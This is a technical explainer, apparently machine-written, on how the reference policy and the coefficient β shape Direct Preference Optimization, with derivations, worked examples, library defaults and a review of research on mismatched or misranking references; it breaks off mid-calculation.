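# Choosing the reference policy for Direct Preference Optimization

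## How the reference policy enters DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person or another language model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO replaces both stages with training directly on the pairs, using a classification loss.

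DPO needs a second language model, called the reference policy, which usually stays frozen throughout training. The loss compares the probabilities under the model being trained with those under the reference. Most practitioners use a copy of the starting model as the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) describes two lines of research that depart from this practice. One removes the reference, and the other strengthens it or updates it during training. Researchers in both report better results than standard DPO. The reference's role in the loss helps explain how both approaches could improve results.

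### Rewards, preferences and the KL penalty

"Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, it means the probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Small differences per token can add up to a large difference between responses. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, they differ by 20 in total, which makes one almost 500 million times as probable as the other.

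In the RLHF pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point, a developer first trains a pretrained model on demonstrations of good responses. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The SFT model then produces two responses to each prompt, and annotators choose between them. To turn the choices into numbers, RLHF assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, it reads:

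P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the reward gap between two responses is 0, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

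RLHF then looks for the policy π_θ that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy matches the reference π_ref, and it grows as the policy shifts probability towards responses unlikely under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that shift. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to text on which the reward model is unreliable.

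### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues get from this objective to the DPO loss in five steps.

1. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.

2. Up to a constant, that average is the KL divergence between π_θ and the distribution π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π_r is the optimal policy. It is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward.

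3. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since the sum runs over every possible text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

4. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

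5. Put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum π_r, and choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as likely as possible. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability in step 4.

The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] thus acts as a reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. The argument assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' preferences, that the policy is flexible enough to represent π_r, and that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Under these assumptions, the choice of reference does not restrict which preferences DPO can express. For any reward function, some policy has implicit rewards that differ from the true ones only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the reference determines which policy that is.

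### One fixed number per pair

The loss becomes easier to read after collecting the terms by model instead of by response. Define the policy margin and the reference margin as

Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x).

The loss for a pair is then

−log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

Yuan and colleagues write it this way, and the code in the appendix of the original DPO paper follows the same order. It computes the policy's difference, then the reference's, and subtracts. Δ_ref has no trainable parameters, so as long as the reference stays frozen, it is one fixed number for each pair, and a developer can calculate all of these numbers before training. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the research institute Ai2's guide to its open training code, describes a script that does this by storing the reference's log-probabilities for the whole dataset and then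 deleting the reference model from memory.

Two reference models that assign very different probabilities to most text would therefore produce the same training run if they had the same Δ_ref on every pair in the dataset. The reference in DPO acts directly only on the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy currently generates. DPO's reference affects other text only indirectly, because all responses share the policy's parameters.

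*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) treats Δ_ref as an adaptive margin, a threshold that differs from pair to pair. When Δ_ref is positive, the policy has to separate the two responses by more than the reference does before the loss on that pair becomes small. When Δ_ref is negative, the loss can become small while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues call such pairs pessimistic. When Δ_ref is close to zero, the reference hardly matters for that pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds a further threshold, which in its simplest variant is a constant subtracted inside σ, the same for all pairs.

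### The gradient weight

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows how much each pair contributes. Write m = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ∇Δ_θ.

The last factor, ∇Δ_θ, is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference appears only in the middle factor, the gradient weight, which is a number between 0 and 1. For a given policy, changing the reference therefore changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

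The weight is 0.5 at m = 0 and falls smoothly as the policy's margin grows relative to the reference's: 0.27 at m = 1, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = 3. Pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly have a weight above one half. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important, because in their experiments a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. (One line in the appendix of their paper prints the argument of σ with the opposite sign, which would give the most weight to pairs that the policy has already learned. The main text has the correct form.)

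When training starts from the reference model itself, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref on every pair, so every pair's weight is σ(0) = 1/2, regardless of β or how wrong the reference is. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes this in its derivation of the gradient, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses it in a proof. Style-Debiased DPO trains on some pairs with the labels reversed, and chooses their weight so that the difference in writing style between the responses cancels out of the average gradient. The cancellation is exact at the first step, because every pair starts with the same factor of 1/2, and only approximate afterwards.

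When the reference is the starting model, as is customary, it does not affect the relative weights of the pairs at the first step. After that, Δ_θ − Δ_ref measures how far the policy has moved on a pair since training began. If the policy moves equally far on two pairs, they lose weight at the same rate, even if the starting model ordered one correctly and the other badly wrong.

### Starting model, reference and β

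DPO usually starts training from the same model it uses as the reference, so descriptions of it often conflate three separate choices: the starting model, the reference and β.

The starting model supplies the policy's initial parameters, and with them its knowledge, its style and the initial value of Δ_θ. The reference supplies only Δ_ref. The loss does not require the two to be the same model. If they differ, the pairs start with unequal weights, so changing only the reference redistributes the training signal among the pairs before the policy has learned anything. Suppose two pairs have starting margins of −20 and +20, and the reference gives every response the same probability, so that Δ_ref is 0 for both. With β = 0.1, their initial weights are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. If the reference were the starting model, as is customary, both weights would be 0.5.

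β sets the exchange rate between reward and log-probability. The equation in step 3 implies that the optimal policy's margin on a pair is

optimal margin = Δ_ref + (reward gap)/β,

so a smaller β takes the optimum further from the reference. The direction is easy to get wrong, since β multiplies the margins inside σ and a larger β looks like a stronger push. Yuan and colleagues define β at one point as the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, although their formula for the optimal policy a few lines later requires it to be the coefficient itself. The derivation above settles the matter: the β in the loss is the β of the penalty.

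*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) shows how much results can depend on β alone. The experiment used two SFT models of 7 billion parameters, each as both starting model and reference, and varied only β. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, the model based on Mistral 7B scored 14.03 with β = 0.1, 16.25 with β = 0.01 and 12.36 with β = 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, did best at β = 0.02, with 10.46. At 0.01 it scored 7.86, below the 8.50 it had before DPO training, and at 0.005 it degenerated. A two-point difference between two references compared at a single β could therefore be an effect of β, so a fair comparison needs a search over β for each reference.

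### A worked pair

Suppose that for one preference pair the reference margin Δ_ref is −20, so the rejected response is about 485 million times as likely as the preferred one under the reference. A small difference per token is enough to produce this ratio, as calculated earlier for 200-token responses. Suppose also that training started from the reference and has raised the policy margin Δ_θ to −10, that β is 0.1, and that the true reward gap is 1.

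The policy's margin is now 10 higher than the reference's. The argument of σ in the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to σ(−1) = 0.27, although the policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. The optimal margin is −20 + 1/0.1 = −10, which the policy has already reached. The ideal DPO solution therefore prefers the rejected response on this pair, even though the labels and the reward estimate are correct.

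A pair at its optimum still has a weight of 0.27 because the optimum assumes many annotators. With a reward gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 73% of them choose the better response and 27% the other. The majority's labels raise the margin with a weight of 0.27 and the minority's lower it with a weight of 0.73, so the two effects cancel once multiplied by their shares of the labels. Real datasets usually contain one label per pair, so this opposing effect is missing, and the loss on that pair, taken alone, keeps falling as Δ_θ grows, with no finite minimum. In practice, Δ_θ stops growing because training ends and other pairs affect the same parameters. The optimal margin is best read as DPO's target, and an actual run may end on either side of it.

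The result also depends heavily on β:

| β | Gradient weight at Δ_θ = −10 | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | −10 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | +80 |

At β = 0.05 the optimum gives the two responses equal probability, and below that value it ranks the preferred response first. In general, for the preferred response to rank first, β has to be smaller than the reward gap divided by the size of the negative reference margin. Lowering β can therefore correct a pair that the reference ranks in the wrong order, without replacing the reference. But β applies to every pair. At β = 0.01, a pair with the same reward gap and a reference margin of +20 has an optimal margin of +120, compared with +30 at β = 0.1. With β this low, the KL penalty does little to keep the policy close to the reference.

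### What training libraries do by default

Most people who use DPO don't write the loss themselves, so the defaults in common libraries largely determine which reference they use. According to *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, the reference is an optional argument, and if the user omits it, the trainer uses the model as it was before DPO training. The trainer can also update the reference at intervals, but this option is off by default. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's Tinker training service, describes the reference as frozen and typically the checkpoint from before DPO. The example command in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* specifies only one model.

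Two libraries differ slightly. AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* lists the reference configuration as required, so users have to at least consider it. Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss* has a switch that replaces the user's reference with one that gives all responses equal probability.

All five recommend or preset β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues also used 0.1 by default, but used 0.5 for summarisation, where they say they did not meaningfully tune it. OpenRLHF gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5, and AReaL gives 0.05 to 0.5. The best values that Liu and colleagues found, 0.01 and 0.02, are below both ranges. The same β also does not always have the same effect across implementations. Ai2's code uses a length-normalised loss by default, which makes the margins much smaller than summing over whole responses does.

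### Data and yardsticks

Much of the research on reference policies uses the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and a handful of measures. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced the dataset and used it to train reward models. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), it contains about 64,000 instructions from existing datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated the resulting 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For DPO, researchers mostly use a binarised version with one preferred and one rejected response per instruction.

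The responses in UltraFeedback thus come from a mixture of other models, and usually not from the SFT model that a researcher wants to train. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* compares these responses with a second set generated by the model being trained. The reference margins varied less on the second set and were closer to zero on average. Results on the original UltraFeedback may therefore overstate how much the choice of reference matters for developers who collect preferences on their own model's responses.

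AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model follows instructions. The model responds to about 800 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each response with one that GPT-4 wrote. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. Since the judge tends to favour long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected score, called the length-controlled (LC) win rate, removes the part due to length. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores of Liu and colleagues quoted above are LC win rates.

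Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, which an automatic pipeline selects from crowdsourced ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with the Chatbot Arena rankings, at a cost of about $20 per evaluation. Such figures come from comparing many models of very different strength, so they are a less reliable guide to a gap of one or two points between two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which is the typical case in research on reference policies. Testing on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 labelled the training data and judges the benchmark, so a policy that has learned GPT-4's preferences from the data will score well.

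Ranking accuracy can be computed without a judge. It is the share of pairs, usually from a held-out part of the dataset, on which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability and so has a positive margin. The accuracy that training libraries log during DPO instead counts the pairs on which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response, which happens whenever Δ_θ exceeds Δ_ref. The worked pair counts as correct under the logged measure but not under ranking accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B with β = 0.1, the implicit reward ordered 71.8% of the validation pairs correctly, while the policy ordered only 49.5% correctly. With β = 0.005, the policy's ranking accuracy reached 70.4%, the highest of the series, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was the lowest of all the DPO-trained versions.

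## The case for the supervised fine-tuned model

DPO usually penalises the policy for departing from the SFT model it is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues point out that this can limit the result, since the penalty discourages good departures as well as bad ones. The case for using the SFT model is that preference data contain little information. The binarised UltraFeedback has one comparison per prompt, and every prompt has an astronomical number of possible replies. Such data can teach a model which of two decent answers people prefer, but very little about how to write a decent answer. The SFT model can already write one, so it makes sense to let the comparisons adjust it and to penalise more drastic changes.

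### What the penalty protects

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves the variety of the policy's output, which Rafailov and colleagues say could otherwise collapse to a single high-reward answer. DPO has the same optimal policy, which is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential in the reward, and both benefits follow from that formula.

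Suppose the SFT model gives a garbled reply a log-probability 100 lower than a fluent one. The optimal policy makes the two equally likely only if the garbled reply's estimated reward is higher by 100β. At β = 0.1 that is a gap of 10, which in the Bradley-Terry model means annotators would choose the garbled reply more than 99.99% of the time. Even a poor reward estimate is unlikely to be that wrong. At β = 0.01 the required gap is only 1, so the SFT model protects much less against errors in the reward estimate. The optimal policy also keeps the SFT model's variety among equally rewarded replies, because their relative probabilities stay the same whatever β is.

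The same reasoning applies to training in several stages. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that run DPO first for safety and then for helpfulness, using the safety-trained model as the reference for the second stage. If the reference were instead the model from before safety training, the penalty would pull the policy back towards behaviour that the first stage had removed.

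However, these are properties of the optimum, which an actual run may not reach, and DPO directly compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the dataset. The protection the reference gives in practice therefore depends on how closely the dataset resembles what the policy generates.

### Where the pairs should come from

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates both responses in each preference pair. The pairs therefore consist mostly of responses typical of the reference, and a policy that stays close to the reference will write similar ones. As a result, the implicit reward is most accurate on the kind of response the policy is likely to produce.

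Most developers reuse a public preference dataset. If the SFT model that produced its responses is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference. If it isn't, they advise creating a reference by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses. This is meant to narrow the gap between the reference in the loss and the distribution that produced the data, which nobody can access.

In the original DPO experiments, the reference model matched the source of the preference data to different degrees. For film reviews, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large and built pairs with a sentiment classifier, so they controlled the whole process. For summaries of Reddit posts, the annotators had compared samples from a different SFT model with similar training. For dialogue, an unknown language model had written the responses, so the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the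 preferred ones. DPO still did well on summaries, where GPT-4 preferred about 61% of its outputs to the human-written ones, against 57% for RLHF with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. In dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. An approximate match can evidently be enough, but none of these comparisons varies only the reference, so they don't show how much the match contributed.

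The distribution that produced the data includes the rejected responses, but a model fine-tuned only on the preferred ones will also tend to favour them, which raises Δ_ref. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, recommend estimating an unknown reference from both responses. That follows the matching argument more strictly, but fine-tuning on the preferred responses probably gives a better starting model. A developer could use a model trained on both responses as the reference and start training from one fine-tuned only on the preferred responses.

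The guide from Thinking Machines describes how to match the model and the preference data by running a light SFT phase to bring the model closer to the data, or by collecting preferences on the model's own responses. Neither method makes the reference good at ranking the responses in each pair as annotators would. When a model generates two responses independently, annotators may prefer the less probable one.

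### When the reference does not match the data

Xu and colleagues define the true reference π_ref as the policy that generated the responses, and call the reference misspecified when the model in the loss, π̂_ref, differs from it. They derive an upper limit on how far DPO's policy can fall short of the best achievable expected reward. Leaving out constants, the limit is

exp(−c/β) + (1/β) · √(v/n) + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖.

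Here n is the number of pairs, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and c is a minimum reward gap between the best response and the next best. As β falls, the first term shrinks because the policy can concentrate on the best response, but the second grows because the policy relies more on a finite sample of comparisons. The third is the typical relative error in the reference's probabilities, and neither more data nor a different β reduces it. Xu and colleagues propose a method, DRPO, for which this error is multiplied by the error of a separate preference model, so the product is small if either the reference or the preference model is accurate.

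The result is weaker evidence against a mismatched reference than it may look. It gives an upper bound on the damage, which does not prove that a mismatch always does damage. Since the choice of reference does not restrict which preferences DPO can express, a flexible enough policy with enough data should still learn the right ones. The proof also assumes that every response has a probability above some fixed ε, and the full bound contains a factor of 1/ε. For responses of hundreds of tokens, ε is so small that the bound is too large to be useful as a number, and it shows only how the different errors combine.

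In one experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated how often a trained policy's film reviews would be preferred to those of an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the correct answer was known. When they used the original base model as the reference instead of the SFT model, the typical error of their estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.05 to 0.26 with 500 preference pairs and from 0.02 to 0.09 with 3,000. The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version is large enough to matter for this estimator. But the experiment evaluated a finished policy and did not train one with the wrong reference.

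In the training experiment on Reddit summaries, the reference was a one-billion-parameter SFT model trained on a filtered subset of the data. Xu and colleagues regard this model as misspecified. DRPO beat DPO and seven of its variants, and they suggest that the misspecified reference probably contributed to DPO's weaker results, but they had no run with a correct reference to check this. DRPO also generates new responses during training and uses a separate preference model, and either could explain the gap. ORPO, which uses no reference, came closest, with DRPO winning 57.5% of comparisons. CPO doesn't use a reference either, yet DRPO won 90% of comparisons against it, so a bad reference cannot explain that loss.

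A defender of the SFT reference would object to this comparison because DPO ran with TRL's default settings, while PPO was tuned over three values of β.

### The answer to poor results: β

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. Since they trained on UltraFeedback, their SFT models did not match the data in Xu and colleagues' sense. The binarised version of the dataset pairs the response that GPT-4 scored highest with one picked at random from the other three. Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs at each β and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

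| β | Mistral 7B: LC win rate | Mistral 7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 7B: LC win rate | Tulu 2 7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

With the usual reference, DPO raised Mistral's score by 6.5 points at β = 0.1 and by 8.7 at the best β. For Tulu 2, the gain rose from 0.9 to 2.0 points. A researcher who tested only β = 0.1 might have attributed the smaller gains to the reference rather than to β.

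The choice of β affects how DPO compares with rival methods. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparable setting, higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, a published DPO model trained from the same Mistral checkpoint with β = 0.1. ORPO's score is also above the 14.03 that Liu and colleagues obtained with DPO at that β, but below their 16.25 at β = 0.01. In their own experiments, dropping the reference from the loss also did worse than well-tuned DPO, although a stronger reference improved results for both models if it was similar enough to the policy.

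The exact scores are imprecise. With about 800 prompts, treating each comparison as a coin toss gives a standard error of around 1.3 points for a score near 16. Mistral's scores at β = 0.02 and 0.01 are therefore indistinguishable, and the dip at 0.05 may be noise. Liu and colleagues also chose the best β using the same benchmark score that they report, which slightly inflates the best result. A third series, on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, peaked at 5.89 with β = 0.02, compared with 4.82 before DPO. But the scores went up and down between neighbouring values of β, and their whole range is about as wide as expected from noise. The clearest result is that two of the three models degenerated once β was small enough.

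The implicit reward ranked between 72% and 78% of the held-out pairs correctly at every β for both 7B models, so DPO learned roughly the same preferences each time. Lowering β let those preferences overturn more of the reference's own ranking, and the policy's ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell, as the formula for the optimal margin predicts. (The study's text calls the correlation between β and this accuracy positive, but it is negative in the reported numbers.)

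It also complicates the defence, because lowering β improves results by weakening the reference. For a pair with Δ_ref = −20, the reference contributes 2 to the argument of σ at β = 0.1, but only 0.2 at β = 0.01. The sweep is good evidence that the SFT model is a workable reference at a suitable β. It doesn't show that the SFT model assigns the right relative probabilities to the responses in each pair, and one could equally conclude that DPO does better when those probabilities have less influence.

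### The end-of-sequence token

To find out why a small β makes training fragile, Liu and colleagues compared the trained Mistral models with the reference by averaging the change in each vocabulary token's log-probability over the validation set. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and that share grew as β fell.

Among the most affected tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model generates to finish its response, lost the most probability. Its probability fell further at smaller β. A lower probability of stopping makes responses longer, and at β = 0.01 they were on average 75% longer than the SFT model's. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a preference for length.

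The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it applies to whole responses. A drop of 10 in the log-probability of a single token makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. Summed over a 200-token response, that drop counts the same as a drop of 0.05 on every token, which would hardly be noticeable. The SFT reference therefore guards against a general drift away from fluent text, but the penalty can remain modest while the model loses its ability to stop.

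### What open training recipes use

Recent open recipes start DPO from an SFT checkpoint, which also becomes the reference if the developer keeps a default like TRL's. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) includes runs that started DPO from the base Llama-3.1-8B without SFT. The same default made the base model the reference in those runs, which is the situation Rafailov and colleagues' advice is meant to avoid.

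Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) adopted a length-normalised version of DPO after comparing algorithms on an early SFT checkpoint. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) follows the same recipe, applying DPO to its own SFT model with Tulu 3's preference data. Ai2's later *Olmo 3* (2025) also uses DPO to improve on what SFT achieves. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Liu, Ranjan and colleagues start DPO from the SFT checkpoint of their 16-billion-parameter model. Neither their section on DPO nor their table of settings mentions a separate reference, so they presumably used a frozen copy of that checkpoint. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) writes the SFT model into the loss as the fixed reference.

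The Instella-MoE recipe sets β to 5, and so does *WildTrace* (2026), which repeats the DPO stage of Olmo 3 from the released SFT model. In plain DPO this would be fifty times the usual 0.1. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* also uses β = 5, but its formula is for length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens, β = 5 is then equivalent to 0.025 in plain DPO, and for two of 500 tokens, to 0.01. These values are close to the best ones in the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan. The other two recipes probably use the same normalised loss. If so, they keep the SFT model as the reference but with a much weaker penalty than the old default. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) still calls 0.1 standard and warns that smaller values risk over-optimisation.

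A poor DPO result is not always evidence against the reference, even when β is well chosen. The Instella-MoE team found at first that DPO left their model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and two balancing mechanisms spread the work among them. These mechanisms had kept running during DPO, and 54% of tokens now went to a different first-choice expert than before. When the team switched balancing off, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the model's helpfulness while preserving its reasoning.

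These recipes no longer follow the advice about matching the data. In the Olmo 3 dataset that the Instella-MoE team used, the preferred response in each pair comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B, because the designers want a large difference in quality. The SFT model generated neither response, so the matching argument can't justify using it as the reference for these pairs. The remaining reasons to use it are its fluency and the value of staying close to a model that already works.

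## The case that this reference is often wrong

An SFT model can write fluent answers and still give the worse of two answers the higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each demonstration but never compares two answers to the same prompt, so it does little to teach the model which answer people prefer. Several research groups have examined how well reference models separate preferred from rejected responses, and they conclude that the reference misleads DPO on a large share of its training pairs.

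### How often the reference misranks a pair

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) computed the ranking accuracy of ten models that could serve as a reference, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, some only pretrained and others also fine-tuned. On 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets, the models rarely ranked well, except on one synthetic dataset. The researchers also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues advise when the original SFT model is unavailable, but ranking accuracy hardly rose. Chen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since such a model learns nothing about how the preferred response compares with the rejected one. Two answers to the same prompt also tend to be similar, so training on one probably makes both more likely.

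Preference training helped less than one might expect. Zephyr 7B DPO, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT had all gone through DPO or RLHF, yet ranked fewer than 60% of examples correctly on the common datasets. (The UltraFeedback figures in this study are not comparable with the others. There, a model had to put all four responses in the right order, which random guessing achieves once in 24 attempts.)

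Yuan and colleagues calculated Δ_ref on the whole UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT version, and a version trained further with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference. The stronger versions had higher margins and fewer pessimistic pairs. But about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic for the SimPO version, even though it had presumably trained on those pairs.

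*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives the most detailed figures, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback labeled by the reward model ArmoRM. The reference margin Δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the term that the reward adds to the optimal margin, (reward gap)/β, averaged only 0.20 at β = 0.1. On 45.5% of the pairs, Δ_ref was so negative that even the optimal policy would not rank the preferred response first.

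Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, plotted Δ_ref over the training steps and saw it fluctuate at random. They take this as a sign that the reference distinguishes poorly between the responses. The plot is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a reference that ranked every pair correctly would also produce a fluctuating curve if its margins varied in size. The reference was frozen, so each pair's margin stayed the same, and the curve moves only because each step draws different pairs.

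A pessimistic share of 45% is close to the 50% expected by chance. If a model writes both responses independently and their quality is unrelated to their probability, the preferred response will be the less probable one half the time. Wu and colleagues, who use the same Llama-3 dataset, describe both responses in each pair as samples from the same policy. The 45.5% therefore suggests that the probabilities of Llama-3-8B-Instruct contain very little information about which of its own answers ArmoRM prefers. It is not evidence that the model writes poorly or systematically gives good answers lower probability.

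An uninformative reference would be harmless if its margins were all close to zero, but they are large. A margin of −47, one standard deviation below zero, makes the rejected response about 10²⁰ times as likely as the preferred one. DPO treats that ratio as a baseline to preserve unless the preference data outweigh it.

### Premature satisfaction

On a pessimistic pair, the gradient weight falls while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. They see it as one form of a mismatch between training and use, because the loss compares the policy with the reference, but the finished model generates text without the reference.

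In their example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1. The policy has improved on the reference by 2, which reduces the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12, but it still ranks the pair wrongly. The worked pair is another case, with a weight of 0.27.

A pessimistic pair's ranking flips when Δ_θ passes zero, and the gradient weight at that point is σ(βΔ_ref). This is 0.12 for the worked pair and 0.009 for a pair with Δ_ref = −47, about one fiftieth of the starting weight. Pessimistic pairs lose weight no faster than others, but Δ_θ has further to rise before their ranking is right. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, on every pair and must fall below log(1 + e^(βΔ_ref)) before the ranking is right. That threshold is 0.13 for the worked pair and 0.009 for the pair at −47, so a training run can remove almost 99% of the loss on a pair without correcting its order.

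Chen and colleagues found that, in practice, DPO rarely flipped the order of two responses, and the reference's probabilities largely determined which pairs the trained policy ranked correctly. They also prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference can make it virtually impossible for DPO to correct the order. But if the reference already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less on that pair, which is only slightly below the starting value, guarantees that the policy does too.

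*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* calls the region where Δ_θ lies above Δ_ref but below zero the "undesirable solution space", and describes policies as becoming trapped there. "Trapped" is too strong, because the gradient always pushes Δ_θ upwards, and its weight shrinks but never reaches zero. A policy stays in the region when training ends too early or when other pairs push the shared parameters in a different direction.

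### Does the equivalence with RLHF fail?

The same paper draws a more fundamental conclusion. Since the optimal margin is Δ_ref + (reward gap)/β, the optimal policy ranks the preferred response first only if

Δ_ref > −(reward gap)/β.

According to the main theorem of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair in the dataset. With 45.5% of pairs violating it, the equivalence would fail on any realistic dataset, and DPO would lose its main theoretical justification.

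A short calculation tests the theorem. Suppose annotators prefer y_w with probability p = σ(reward gap), as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the dataset contains their choices in those proportions. With m = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

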